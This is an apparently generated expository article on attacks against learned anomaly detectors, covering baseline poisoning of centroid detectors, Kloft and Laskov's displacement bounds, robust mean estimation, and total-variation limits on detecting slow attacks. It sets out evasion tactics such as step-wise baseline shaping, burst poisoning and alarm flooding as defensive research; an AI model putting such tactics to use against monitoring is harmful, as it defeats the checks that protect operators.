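# Robustness of machine learning to planned deception, and anomaly detection when the adversary shapes the baseline

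## Deception, anomaly detection and the learned baseline

Anomaly detection can catch attacks, fraud and faults without a list of what they look like. An anomaly detector learns a model of normal data, called its baseline, and flags whatever departs from it by more than a set threshold. Banks can run detectors on card payments, companies on network traffic, and factories on sensor readings. Most detectors have to relearn their baseline from time to time because what counts as normal changes. However, the people a detector should catch can often influence the data it learns from.

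Suppose a tank in a chemical plant normally sits at 60 degrees. Every Sunday, a detector retrains by averaging the past week's temperature readings, because the tank runs warmer in summer and the equipment ages. It raises an alarm at any reading more than 4 degrees from that average. An intruder who controls the heater wants to raise the tank to 80 degrees, where it will do damage. Going straight to 80 would trip the alarm, so the intruder holds the tank at 63 for a week. No alarm sounds, and on Sunday the average becomes 63. The intruder holds the tank at 66 the next week, then at 69, and continues in 3-degree steps. After six weeks the average is 78, and the intruder can go to 80 without tripping the alarm, which now sounds only above 82.

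The detector's calculations were correct, but the intruder picked the data. The result is a shaped baseline, one that an adversary has deliberately influenced so that a later attack looks normal. A fixed cut-off at 70 degrees would have stopped the intruder in the fourth week, but someone has to know in advance where to set it. That is often impossible for network traffic or card payments, which is much of the reason for learning a baseline instead.

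### The centroid detector

The tank has a single measurement. Most detectors watch many at once (for network traffic, say, the size and the delay of each packet), and each event then becomes a point in a space with one dimension per measurement. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out what an attacker can do to the simplest detector of this type. In training, it takes the mean of the n training points:

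c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

In use, it flags any new point x that lies farther than a radius r from that centre:

‖x − c‖ > r

The detector treats a point as normal if it lies within a distance r of c, the mean of the n training points. The method is crude, but researchers have used it on network intrusions, wireless sensors and jet engine vibration. If the detector learns continuously and n is fixed, each new point x replaces an old point x_old and moves the centre by (x − x_old)/n, so with a thousand points, no single one moves it much.

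Two numbers describe how well a detector performs: the detection rate, which is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of normal events that do. Both rise as the threshold r shrinks, so where attacks and normal events overlap, choosing a threshold means trading missed attacks against false alarms.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events a day, 10 of which are attacks. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate catches 9 of the attacks, but it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless events. The staff therefore get about 1,009 alarms a day, and fewer than one in a hundred is real.

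Improving the detection rate hardly helps, because even a perfect rate adds only one real alarm. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold removes 900 false alarms, but even then only 9 of the remaining 109 alarms are real. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument for a small computer installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each touching ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 before two thirds of the alarms were real. At that false-alarm rate, lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces the share of real alarms only to 58%. With perfect detection but a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the share is about 2%.

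Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, and drew instead on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships. These suggested that most operators would have stopped trusting a device well before half its alarms were false. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, argues that analysts' attention, rather than computing power, limits detection at a large company, and so scores detectors by the share of attacks they find within ten false alarms a day. In Canale's simulated company network, a set of fixed rules found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, the same rules found only 1%, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

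### Retraining and what it lets in

Normal behaviour changes, so the defender can't defeat the trick with the tank by training once on carefully checked data. Concept drift, the change over time in the data a model sees, makes a detector less accurate. Even harmless novelty can greatly affect its results. Canale tested a malware classifier that sent 0.09% of harmless programs for closer inspection when they were built with tools familiar from its training data, and 29.9% when the tools were new to it.

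Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, use "concept drift" more narrowly, only for changes in the behaviours themselves. When the same behaviours become more or less common, they call it data drift. They say both are a particular problem in security because honest users keep doing new things, attackers take up new tools, and attackers deliberately change tactics because defenders are tracking them.

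*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining only when a separate test reports drift. The second policy saves work, but an attacker can manufacture drift that sets off the same test as legitimate change, and the model is then retrained on the attacker's data. Kloft and Laskov describe the attacker's access in terms of file permissions. The attacker has no "write" permission to alter existing training data, but anyone who can send traffic to the server has "append" permission. The defender could average over everything the detector has ever seen, which makes the centre of the learned baseline much harder to shift, but the detector then barely follows legitimate change.

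Human checking reduces an attacker's opportunity to poison the retraining data but doesn't eliminate it. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a defender who retrains on the samples that have drifted furthest, after analysts have labelled each one correctly. The attacker adds a hidden pattern to harmless programs and uploads them to the sharing platforms from which the defender collects samples. Although every label is correct, the attacker aims to make the model associate the pattern with harmless software, so that malware carrying it can pass later. In fraud detection, labels may also arrive late, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that corrupted data can then enter a retraining batch before anyone notices.

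An attacker can exploit continuous learning, but may also already be present when the defender collects the original training data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that work on industrial plants has concentrated on continuous learning, and that researchers in that field have studied corruption of training data far less than attacks on finished models.

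### Evasion, poisoning and flooding

The intruder at the chemical plant used poisoning, which means influencing the data a model learns from so that it later errs as the attacker wants. Another option was evasion, which means changing an attack so that a fixed, already trained model misses it. For example, the intruder could have looked for a way to spoil the product at 63 degrees, inside the range that already counted as normal. A cruder option was to flood the staff with false alarms by nudging the heater at random until the alarm sounded twenty times a night and they switched it off.

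Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, gave the field its standard way of sorting these, along three axes:

- Influence. A causative attack alters the training data; an exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits mistakes the model already makes.
- Security violation. An integrity attack gets something harmful through. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable.
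- Specificity. A targeted attack concerns one particular input or a few, an indiscriminate attack any of a broad class. This axis is a matter of degree.

Poisoning the tank's detector is a targeted causative integrity attack. Evasion is an exploratory integrity attack, and flooding is an exploratory availability attack. Four years later, the same group extended the scheme in *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), using a spam filter as the example. Suppose the filter counts words and ignores their order, and a spammer plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer can first send harmless messages reading "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Once the filter has been retrained on those as legitimate mail, the advertisement looks legitimate too. In an evasion attack, the spammer would instead replace the giveaway words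 with rarer synonyms, leaving the training data unchanged.

The current official taxonomy is Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Machine Learning*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks by timing, with poisoning during training and evasion at deployment, and it keeps integrity and availability as attack goals and adds privacy. It fits this subject imperfectly because its index of availability attacks has no entry for flooding with false alarms. It also classes the poisoning of centroid detectors as an availability attack, whereas Kloft and Laskov class it as an integrity attack.

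Both labels partly apply. After six weeks the tank's detector misses the attack at 80 degrees, which is a failure of integrity, but it would also raise a false alarm if the tank returned to its normal 60. Moving the ball of accepted readings towards the attack leaves some normal readings outside it. The resulting false alarms can alert the defender, which is why Kloft and Laskov also analyse an attacker who has to keep the number of false alarms below some limit.

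The missing entry for flooding may matter more. Barreno and colleagues found few exploratory availability attacks on learning systems, and suspected that attackers who only want to shut down a service have easier ways to do it. But a flood can also hide real attacks from the people who review alarms. If an attacker sends 5,000 odd-looking, harmless events into the network described earlier, the 9 real alarms are among 6,009. The detector still detects the same attacks, but the chance that a person looks at the right alarm falls by a factor of about six. The idea is older than learned detectors. Axelsson cites a 1948 source for the advice that burglars should tackle an ordinary alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

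### An opponent with a plan

Learning algorithms cope fairly well with random errors in their training data, but planned errors can do much more damage, as the centroid detector shows. Suppose the training set holds 1,000 points and 100 bad points arrive, each replacing an average old one. If each bad point lies at distance r from the centre, where r is the detector's radius, it moves the centre by r/1000. Random errors point in all directions and largely cancel, so the typical total shift is √100 × r/1000, or r/100. An attacker would place all 100 points in the direction of the planned attack, which moves the centre by r/10, ten times as far with the same amount of bad data.

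Ordinary drift can have a steady direction, as when summer comes, but it has no connection to the alarm threshold. The intruder raised the tank's temperature by 3 degrees a week because the alarm sounded at 4. If the defenders had lowered the threshold to 2, the intruder would have raised the temperature by 1.5 degrees a week and taken longer. Deception is planned when the early steps make sense only in view of a later one, and adaptive when the deceiver changes the steps in response to the defence. Most learning theory assumes that training data and future data come from the same distribution. Barreno and colleagues (2010) call the breakdown of this assumption the crux, since an attacker with some control over either set of data can easily violate it.

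Calling a system "robust" therefore means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In Kloft and Laskov's threat model, the attacker wants one particular point accepted, knows the algorithm and the exact current centre, and can add points but not edit or delete any. They then add limits, one at a time, on the attacker's share of the traffic and on the false alarms the attack may cause. Yang and colleagues assume a weaker attacker who has seen only a tenth of the training data and can add features to a program but not remove them, because removal could break it. A defence that works against Yang and colleagues' attacker might fail immediately against Kloft and Laskov's.

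Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows how a detector works. The assumption comes from a principle in cryptography, named after August Kerckhoffs, who published a study of military ciphers in 1883. Under this principle, a cipher's security should depend only on its key, with everything else treated as public. Kloft and Laskov go further and assume the attacker also knows the trained model, because an attacker who sees the same traffic as the detector can train roughly the same baseline. Barreno and colleagues had already questioned, in 2006, how much keeping the training data secret would help. An attacker can also map a system's decision boundary by trial and error if the system reports which requests it denies.

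NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who can at most send inputs and see the outputs, with a range of gray-box cases in between. It considers black-box attacks the most practical. Assuming that the attacker knows the system may therefore lead designers to reject a defence that would work well against real attackers. Even so, Barreno and colleagues prefer to err towards overestimating the attacker. This seems right for a detector, because its owner has no way to replace what normal traffic looks like as a cipher's owner can replace a leaked key in minutes.

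### What each kind of evidence can establish

Kloft and Laskov hold that experiments cannot establish security, because security concerns what could happen and not what happens on average. Experiments can still show that a defence is insecure, since a single successful attack proves that it can fail. Unsuccessful attacks are weaker evidence, and how weak depends on how hard the testers tried and whether they designed the attacks with the defence in mind. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then fell to stronger ones. Adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks generated against it, is well regarded in large part because it has held up better than most defences.

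A proof covers every attacker who meets its assumptions, including attackers nobody has thought of. Kloft and Laskov's bounds, for example, cap how far an attacker who controls a limited share of the traffic can move a centroid. The bounds don't apply if the attacker controls more. Proofs also tend to cover simple detectors. NIST notes that widely used learning algorithms lack security proofs of the strongest kind found in cryptography, and that most defences are used because they appear to work.

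Game models include the adaptation that a single experiment leaves out. In Barreno and colleagues' 2010 model, the defender picks a learning procedure, the attacker picks a way of producing data, and the losses from the resulting errors are added up. Such a model can show that a policy that looks sensible against today's attacks would encourage a worse one. Its results depend on the losses it assumes. For simplicity, Barreno and colleagues assume that whatever hurts the defender benefits the attacker equally, which may not be true for real criminals and spies.

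Only cases from the field, in deployed systems or in war and intelligence, show what real adversaries bother to do and how patient they are. But a case is recorded only if someone discovers the deception, and the best deceptions are the least likely to be discovered. The number of known cases is therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how much higher the true number is.

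## Proofs about how far an attacker can move a baseline

Researchers have proved how fast an attacker can move the baseline of a centroid detector, and under what conditions the attacker will fail no matter how long they try. The problem arose in the design of detectors for email viruses and network intrusions. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) traces the first analysis to Nelson (2005) and Nelson and Joseph (2006), who studied a ball of fixed radius around the mean. Kloft and Laskov extended the analysis to detectors that discard old data and to attackers who supply only part of the new data.

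### Displacement and the attacker's best point

The detector starts with a centre c₀, computed from clean data, and a fixed radius r. A fixed radius is realistic because operators usually tune it by hand after looking at false alarms. If the detector learned its own radius, the attacker could poison that too. The detector adds a new point to its training data only if the point lies within r of the current centre. The attacker has a target A that starts outside this ball, such as a particular exploit, and succeeds once the centre is within r of A.

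Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress by displacement, which is how far the centre has moved towards the target, in radii. If a is the arrow of length 1 that points from c₀ towards A, the displacement after i new points is

Dᵢ = (cᵢ − c₀) · a / r

The dot product measures movement towards A and excludes sideways movement. An attacker whose target lies 4 radii from the original centre needs a displacement of 3 radii, because the ball extends one radius from its centre. At the chemical plant, the target was 20 degrees above normal and the radius was 4 degrees, so the target was 5 radii away and the intruder needed a displacement of 4 radii.

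Points far from the centre are useless to the attacker, since the detector throws them away. Among the points it accepts, those on the edge of the ball pull hardest, and an edge point pulls entirely towards A only if it lies on the line from the centre to A. The best choice is therefore

x = c + r·a

After each such point the ball shifts slightly, so the next point can be slightly farther out. Even if the attacker sends a huge batch before the detector retrains, the centre moves by at most r, because the average of points within r of the old centre is also within r of it.

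### Remembering everything, and forgetting

Suppose the detector keeps every point it has ever accepted. It starts with n points, so the first attack point makes up 1/(n + 1) of the data and moves the centre by that fraction of a radius. The next one moves it by 1/(n + 2), and so on:

Dᵢ = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

A displacement of D therefore takes at least n(e^D − 1) attack points. With 1,000 original points and a displacement of 3, that is about 19,100. Nelson and Joseph's result is that the number of attack points needed grows exponentially with the displacement.

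Now suppose the detector limits its memory to n points. In the simplest version, each new point replaces one copy of the current average, so a new point always has weight 1/n, however long the attack has been running. Every attack point then gains 1/n of a radius:

Dᵢ = i/n

A displacement of 3 now takes 3,000 points instead of 19,100, and the next radius costs only another 1,000.

Unlimited memory slows honest change as much as it slows an attack, because the bound ln(1 + i/n) holds for any accepted points, whoever sent them. If legitimate traffic shifted by 3 radii, the detector would need at least 19,100 honest points to follow it, even if they arrived in the most convenient order. The next shift of the same size would take about 383,000, because the detector would by then be averaging over 20,100 points. With a fixed window, each shift could take as few as 3,000. A large fixed window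 is a compromise, but doubling its size halves the speed at which the detector follows both attackers and honest users.

Choosing more carefully which points to forget doesn't solve this. Dropping the oldest point or a random one gives much the same result as dropping the average. Dropping the stored point most similar to the new one keeps the remaining data varied, but the displacement still grew linearly when Kloft and Laskov simulated this rule with 100 stored points and 500 attack points, in 2 to 100 dimensions. In high dimensions, it grew faster than under the simplest rule.

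### When honest data pulls back

So far the attacker has supplied every new point. Usually honest data keeps arriving too, and this changes the result completely. Let v be the attacker's share of the new points, and suppose the centre has already moved by D radii. An attack point pushes it 1/n farther. An honest point, which on average lies at the original centre, pulls it back by D/n. On average, then, the next point changes the displacement by

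(v − (1 − v)D) / n

The farther the centre has moved, the more strongly honest points pull it back. The expected displacement therefore approaches, but never exceeds, D = v/(1 − v), where the attacker's push and this pull balance. The limit is about 0.05 for a 5% share and 0.25 for a 20% share. An expected displacement of 3 requires a share of more than 75%. With a 5% share and a window of 1,000, the attacker gets 94% of the way to the limit by the time 3,000 points have arrived, honest and malicious combined, and can gain only the other 6% by continuing for years.

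The table shows what an attacker needs to achieve different displacements when the detector starts with 1,000 points. The two middle columns are for an attacker who supplies all the new data.

| Displacement | Attack points, unlimited memory | Attack points, fixed window | Share needed if honest data keeps arriving (fixed window) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51 | 50 | 4.8% |
| 0.25 | 284 | 250 | 20% |
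| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 | 75% |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 | 83% |

Some of the assumptions behind the cap favour the attacker, who is assumed to have one fixed target, to know the algorithm and the exact centre at every moment, and to be able to produce any point. In practice, an attacker may be unable to build a real request that corresponds to the ideal point. Kloft and Laskov accept this possible overestimate because overestimating an attacker is safer than underestimating one.

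Other assumptions favour the defender, namely that attack points arrive at random and at a constant rate, and that honest points always average out at the original centre. The last assumption conflicts with the reason the detector relearns its baseline, which is that honest behaviour drifts. If honest behaviour does drift, the push from attack points and the pull from honest points balance around the new honest average, so the drift moves the baseline part of the way for an attacker whose target lies in that direction.

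The cap also depends on the detector accepting every honest point, however far the ball has moved. A real detector would reject the honest points that now lie outside the ball. Those are the points that would have pulled it back hardest, so the attack speeds up just as it starts to succeed. However, each rejected honest point is also a false alarm, so Kloft and Laskov add a rule that returns the detector to a safe earlier state if its false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α. The cap becomes

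(v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α))

With a 5% share and a limit of 0.5%, this is 0.058, barely more than the 0.053 from the simpler formula. Raising the limit to 10% gives 0.17. The proof also requires honest data to spread equally towards and away from the target.

If the limit is too low, the detector almost never learns, and if it is too high, the attack gets through. Someone also has to work out which alarms are false. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, say for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false alarm rate reliably, and only then letting the detector learn from it. If the defender can't tell odd but harmless traffic from honest traffic, an attacker could use it to trigger the rule and keep the detector from learning at all.

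### The test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their results on ten days of web requests recorded at a Fraunhofer research institute. They drew 2,950 of the 145,069 requests at random. For attacks, they used 69 instances of 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing defences. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. This gives nearly 17 million dimensions, but about 250 captured 99% of the variation.

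They first tested an attacker with full control of the new data against a detector that stored 250 requests and, for each new one, dropped the stored request most similar to it. Because the requests had to be valid, the attacker stitched them together from pieces of ordinary ones and hid the result where a web server ignores it. All 20 exploits got through once the attacker had overwritten between 2% and 35% of the stored data. The attack moved at about half the speed that theory predicts for the simplest forgetting rule. They attribute this to the approximations needed to build real requests.

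Next they limited the attacker's share of the traffic. The exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the ball, so the formula predicted that the attacker would need 5.5% of the traffic for the nearest exploit and 15.2% for the farthest. They checked this by simulating attacks with those two exploits. The attack with the nearest succeeded with a 6% share and failed with 4.5%, while the attack with the farthest succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%. These results agree very well with the predictions, though the honest traffic came from a fixed pool of recorded requests and so had little chance to drift.

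The distances seem to me the most important numbers here, because all of these real exploits were just outside the ball. At such short distances, the exponential protection of unlimited memory adds almost nothing. For the most distant exploit, an attacker facing 1,000 stored points would need 196 attack points with unlimited memory and 179 without it.

Kloft and Laskov argue that generating 5 to 20% of the traffic on a highly visible site would be prohibitively expensive. That may be right for such sites, but the institute received only about 14,500 requests a day. An attacker could generate 5.5% of its traffic by sending about 840 requests a day, or about one every 100 seconds, and 15.2% by sending about 2,600 a day.

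### Estimates for other detectors

The proofs also hold for centroid detectors that use kernels, similarity functions that let a simple ball represent a complicated region of the original data. They don't cover detectors that work in other ways, such as neural networks. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* (Bhargava, 2019) studied three common alternatives. DBSCAN groups closely packed points into clusters and treats points outside them as anomalous. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how crowded the area around a point is with how crowded the areas around its neighbours are. A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary between normal data and everything else.

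For each of these, Bhargava estimated the smallest number of poison points an attacker should expect to need for an attack the defender has never seen. The motivating example is a thief with a stolen credit card who wants to make one large purchase. Disguising it as a small purchase would defeat the purpose, so the thief makes other transactions to make the large one look normal. Bhargava checked the estimates against the number of poison points needed for actual anomalies, including network intrusions and card fraud, in standard test datasets.

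Such estimates can help a company decide whether to use a detector, but they are weaker than Kloft and Laskov's bounds because an expected minimum is an average, and a particular attack may need far fewer points. Bhargava also found that a defender can detect the poisoning from the drift it causes, but only by making the detector perform somewhat worse in ordinary use.

### Why a median resists what a mean does not

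Statisticians have worked on corrupted data since the 1960s, mostly for a single fixed dataset and not for a detector that keeps retraining. Their standard starting point is Huber's contamination model, which *How Hard Is Robust Mean Estimation?* (2019) defines in one line. Each data point comes from the mixture

(1 − v)P + vQ

where P is the honest distribution and Q is anything at all. The task is to estimate the mean of P without knowing which points came from Q. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, mostly assume a stronger adversary, who looks at the honest sample first and then replaces up to a share v of it with arbitrary points. Kloft and Laskov's attacker falls somewhere between the two, seeing everything but only able to add.

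A single bad reading can move a mean by any amount. If a thousand readings average 60 and someone adds a reading of a million, the mean rises to about 1,059. The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, hardly moves, because the bad reading counts only as one more on the high side. Suppose the honest readings follow a bell curve and the attacker supplies 5% of the data, all of it on the high side. The median then rises by 0.07 standard deviations, no matter how extreme the bad readings are. With a 20% share it rises by 0.32, and with 49% by about 2.1. An attacker who supplies more than half of the data can move the median anywhere.

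The centroid detector's centre is harder to move than an ordinary mean because the detector discards points outside its radius, but a median is even harder to move. For a single normally distributed measurement and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the radius is about 3.3 standard deviations. An attacker who controls 5% of the points can therefore move the centre by about 0.17 standard deviations, more than twice as far as they could move the median.

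### Many measurements at once

Taking the median of each measurement separately works badly when there are many measurements, because an error of about v in each of d measurements adds up, by Pythagoras, to a total of about v√d. The ordinary mean has a similar problem, even after the defender removes every extreme point. With d independent measurements, small deviations add up to put a typical honest point about √d standard deviations from the mean. An attacker can put all the bad points at that same distance in a single direction, so that none is unusually far out but together they move the mean by about v√d standard deviations. With 400 measurements and 5% bad points, the mean moves by about one standard deviation.

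This loss is not visible in the cap on the centroid detector's displacement because the cap is expressed in radii. To accept honest points, the detector needs a radius of at least about √d standard deviations, so a displacement of v/(1 − v) radii is again roughly v√d standard deviations.

*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) recounts that for decades, the defender had to accept this error or use a method whose running time grew exponentially with the number of measurements. The best-known of these slow methods, Tukey's median, in effect takes a median along every possible direction. Around 2016, two groups found fast methods with much smaller error. Lai, Rao and Vempala were one group. Diakonikolas, Kane and four colleagues were the other, and theirs was the first fast method whose error doesn't grow with the number of measurements.

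The defender only has to find the bad points that together move the mean. To move it, these points have to lie in roughly the same direction, which raises the variance in that direction. In the example with 400 measurements, the bad points lie 20 standard deviations out in one direction and raise the variance there from 1 to about 20. A procedure called filtering finds the direction in which the data varies most. If the variance there is about what honest data would produce, the mean of the data must be close to the true mean, and the procedure stops. Otherwise, it removes or down-weights the points farthest out in that direction and repeats the search. Filtering discards some honest points, but Diakonikolas and Kane show how to ensure that it discards more bad ones.

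The guarantee depends on what the defender knows about honest data. If the defender knows that its tails are no heavier than a bell curve's, the error, in standard deviations, is at most proportional to v√log(1/v). If the defender knows only that the variance is limited, the bound is proportional to √v. For a 5% share (v = 0.05), the bounds are about 0.09 and 0.22, before constant factors. No method can improve either bound by more than a constant factor.

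More data can't remove this error. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why for data that follow a bell curve. If the centres of two bell curves differ by a distance proportional to v, the attacker can add different bad data to each so that the two mixtures are identical. Even with infinite data, the defender could learn only the mixture, not which of the two curves the good data came from. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, calls Huber's model "quite pessimistic" for this reason, and notes that researchers know little about which realistic limits on the bad data would help when each data point has many measurements.

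The 2016 guarantees are hard to apply to a detector that has to keep up with change, because they need a sample of at least about d/v² points. With 250 dimensions, roughly what the web traffic had, and a 5% share, that is 100,000 points before constant factors, whereas Kloft and Laskov trained on 250 or 1,000. A window of 100,000 points would adapt very slowly to legitimate changes in the data. The best methods are also not always practical to compute. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026) describes a multivariate trimmed mean that achieves the optimal error under weak assumptions but has no known fast implementation.

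A detector also can't wait for all the data before it sets a baseline. *Online Robust Mean Estimation* (2023) considers a group of sensors, some of them malicious, and an algorithm that must give an estimate at each of T time steps. A fast method exists for this too, but its guaranteed error is larger by a factor of about log T. Using it in the chemical plant would mean installing several independent thermometers and assuming that the intruder controls only a few of them.

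### How an attacker can exceed the cap

All the strong guarantees assume a limit on the attacker's share of the data, and the defender can't confirm from the data alone that the limit holds. An attacker with more than half of the data can supply a false majority with the same shape as the honest data but a different centre. No algorithm can then tell which is which without outside information. Even when the share is small, the defender usually has to guess it. The online method in *Robust Online and Distributed Mean Estimation Under Adversarial Data Corruption* (2022), for example, takes an upper bound on the corrupted share as given. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) finds that not knowing the share is a disadvantage when the defender also wants a reliable margin of error around the estimate.

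On an open network, an attacker can often gain a larger share of the data by sending more requests. Sending three for every honest one gives the attacker a 75% share, which takes few requests if honest traffic is light, as it may be at night or on a small site. The same problem arises when a company learns a separate baseline for each customer, since a thief who takes over a rarely used account may soon supply most of its recent data. At the chemical plant, the intruder controlled the heater and so determined every reading. This made the intruder's share 100%, and v/(1 − v) sets no limit at that share.

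An attacker can also break the assumption while keeping to a small average share, by sending everything at once. Suppose a site gets 10,000 requests a day, its detector has a window of 1,000, and the defender limits each sender to 5% of a day's traffic. If the attacker spreads the 500 allowed requests evenly over the day, they can achieve an expected displacement of only about 0.05. If the attacker sends them in an unbroken run at three in the morning, they achieve 0.5, because the attacker supplies all the new data during the run. The most distant of Kloft and Laskov's exploits needed 0.179. Honest traffic would pull the centre back during the day, but the exploit only has to get through once. A limit on the attacker's share therefore has to hold over periods much shorter than the detector's window. Even then, it doesn't stop an attack that already lies inside the ball, since that attack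 doesn't require moving the centre.

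## Proofs about what a detector cannot see

A better detector might catch an attack that lies inside a centroid detector's ball by using a more complicated boundary or analyzing many events together. But every detector, however it is trained, faces a limit that depends only on how much attacks differ from normal events.

### The total variation bound

Suppose 50% of a company's honest logins happen in the morning, 45% in the afternoon and 5% at night. An intruder with stolen passwords makes 40% of their logins in the morning, 35% in the afternoon and 25% at night. Night logins are 20 percentage points more common for the intruder, and no other group of logins has a bigger excess. The total variation distance between the two patterns is therefore 0.2. In general, if P is the distribution of normal events and Q the distribution of attacks, the distance is the largest such excess over all possible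 sets S of events:

TV(P, Q) = max over S of [Q(S) − P(S)]

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. A detector flags some set S, so its detection rate is Q(S) and its false-alarm rate is P(S). It follows immediately that

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

At a distance of 0.2 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, no detector catches more than 21% of attacks. This holds even if P and Q are known exactly and computing power is unlimited. Flagging at random doesn't help either, because a randomised detector is an average of deterministic ones.

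Most detectors will do much worse than 21%. If the company flags every night login, it catches 25% of the intruder's logins, but its false-alarm rate is 5%. To reduce that rate to 1%, it can flag only one in five night logins, which catches 5% of the intruder's logins. A detector gets close to 21% only if about a fifth of the attacks involve behavior that honest users almost never show.

The distance depends on what the defender measures. If the company also records which device each person uses, the intruder's unfamiliar laptop may bring the distance close to 1. An extra measurement can never reduce the distance, because a detector can ignore it. The attacker's goal can also limit how closely the attack matches normal behavior. An intruder whose logins match the staff's perfectly still has to copy the files, and a chemical tank at 80 degrees is measurably different from one at 60, however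 slowly the temperature rose.

### Slow attacks and the square-root law

An attacker can also spread the harm over many events, each almost normal. To bound the distance for a long series of readings, it helps to use relative entropy, written KL, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. Relative entropy adds up over independent readings, and Pinsker's inequality converts it back into a distance:

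TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

If each reading follows a bell curve and the attacker shifts it by δ standard deviations, the relative entropy is δ²/2 per reading and nδ²/2 for n readings. The distance is then at most δ√n/2.

For example, a thief could take 0.004 litres from each of 10,000 deliveries at a fuel depot where the metered size of a delivery varies with a standard deviation of 1 litre. The distance is at most 0.004 × 100 / 2 = 0.2, yet the thief gets 40 litres, or 40 standard deviations of a single reading. Over 1,000,000 deliveries, the thief could stay within the same limit by taking 0.0004 litres each time, for a total of 400 litres.

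The theft stays hidden because the random variation in honest deliveries also adds up. The total of 10,000 deliveries has a standard deviation of 100 litres, so a shortfall of 40 litres is unremarkable. The bound from Pinsker's inequality slightly overstates how well the defender can do, since the exact total variation distance is 0.16. The best possible detector, which adds up the readings, catches the thief only 2.7% of the time at a 1% false-alarm rate.

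However, the thief has to take less and less from each delivery. Someone who kept taking 0.004 litres for a million deliveries would get 4,000 litres, but the same detector would catch them 95% of the time. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves the corresponding result for a radio sender hiding a message in noise from a listening warden. It requires the warden's false-alarm and miss probabilities to add up to at least 1 − ε, which is the same as keeping the total variation distance at or below ε. If the sender knows a minimum level for the warden's noise, the number of bits they can hide in n uses of the channel grows as √n. If they try to exceed this rate, either the warden is certain to detect them in the long run or the receiver can't decode the message reliably.

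The law has exceptions that favour the sender. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) found the same square-root growth for channels with a finite set of symbols, as long as no mixture of the other symbols looks to the warden exactly like silence. If such a mixture exists, the sender can transmit all the time without changing the statistics of what the warden observes. An attacker who can build an attack entirely from ordinary actions, in their ordinary proportions, is in the same position. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) gives another exception, in which the sender hides the message in the timing of items in a queue. The amount hidden can then grow in proportion to n, given a large enough secret key.

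Other information can easily expose the thief. A yearly stocktake that measures the depot's fuel to within 5 litres would immediately reveal a loss of 400 litres. The trick also fails when the harm has to happen all at once, because raising the temperature by 0.004 degrees on 10,000 separate occasions never makes it more than 0.004 degrees too high.

### When the defender doesn't know the true baseline

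The calculation assumed that the defender knows exactly what normal deliveries look like, but a real defender has to estimate it. Suppose the depot estimates the average delivery from m clean readings and then compares n new ones with it. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of √(1/n + 1/m), so the thief can stay within the same limit by taking

δ = 0.4 √(1/n + 1/m)

litres each time. As n grows, this no longer shrinks to zero. It levels off at 0.4/√m, and from then on the hidden total grows in proportion to time. The table shows how much the thief can take while keeping the distance at or below 0.2.

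| Clean readings behind the baseline | Litres hidden in 10,000 deliveries | Litres hidden in 1,000,000 deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline known exactly | 40 | 400 |
| 1,000,000 | 40 | 566 |
| 10,000 | 57 | 4,020 |
| 1,000 | 133 | 12,655 |

A longer clean history helps only while it still describes normal behaviour. If the average delivery can drift by 0.05 litres without any theft, for reasons the depot can't identify, a thief can hide an average theft of 0.05 litres per delivery indefinitely. Over a million deliveries, that comes to 50,000 litres.

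The defender's position is worse if the attack is already in the training data. Suppose attacks make up a share v of that data, and the defender sets the threshold so that the detector flags a share α of it. The attacks that the detector would flag are part of what it flags in training, so v × (detection rate) can't exceed α. Hence

detection rate ≤ α / v

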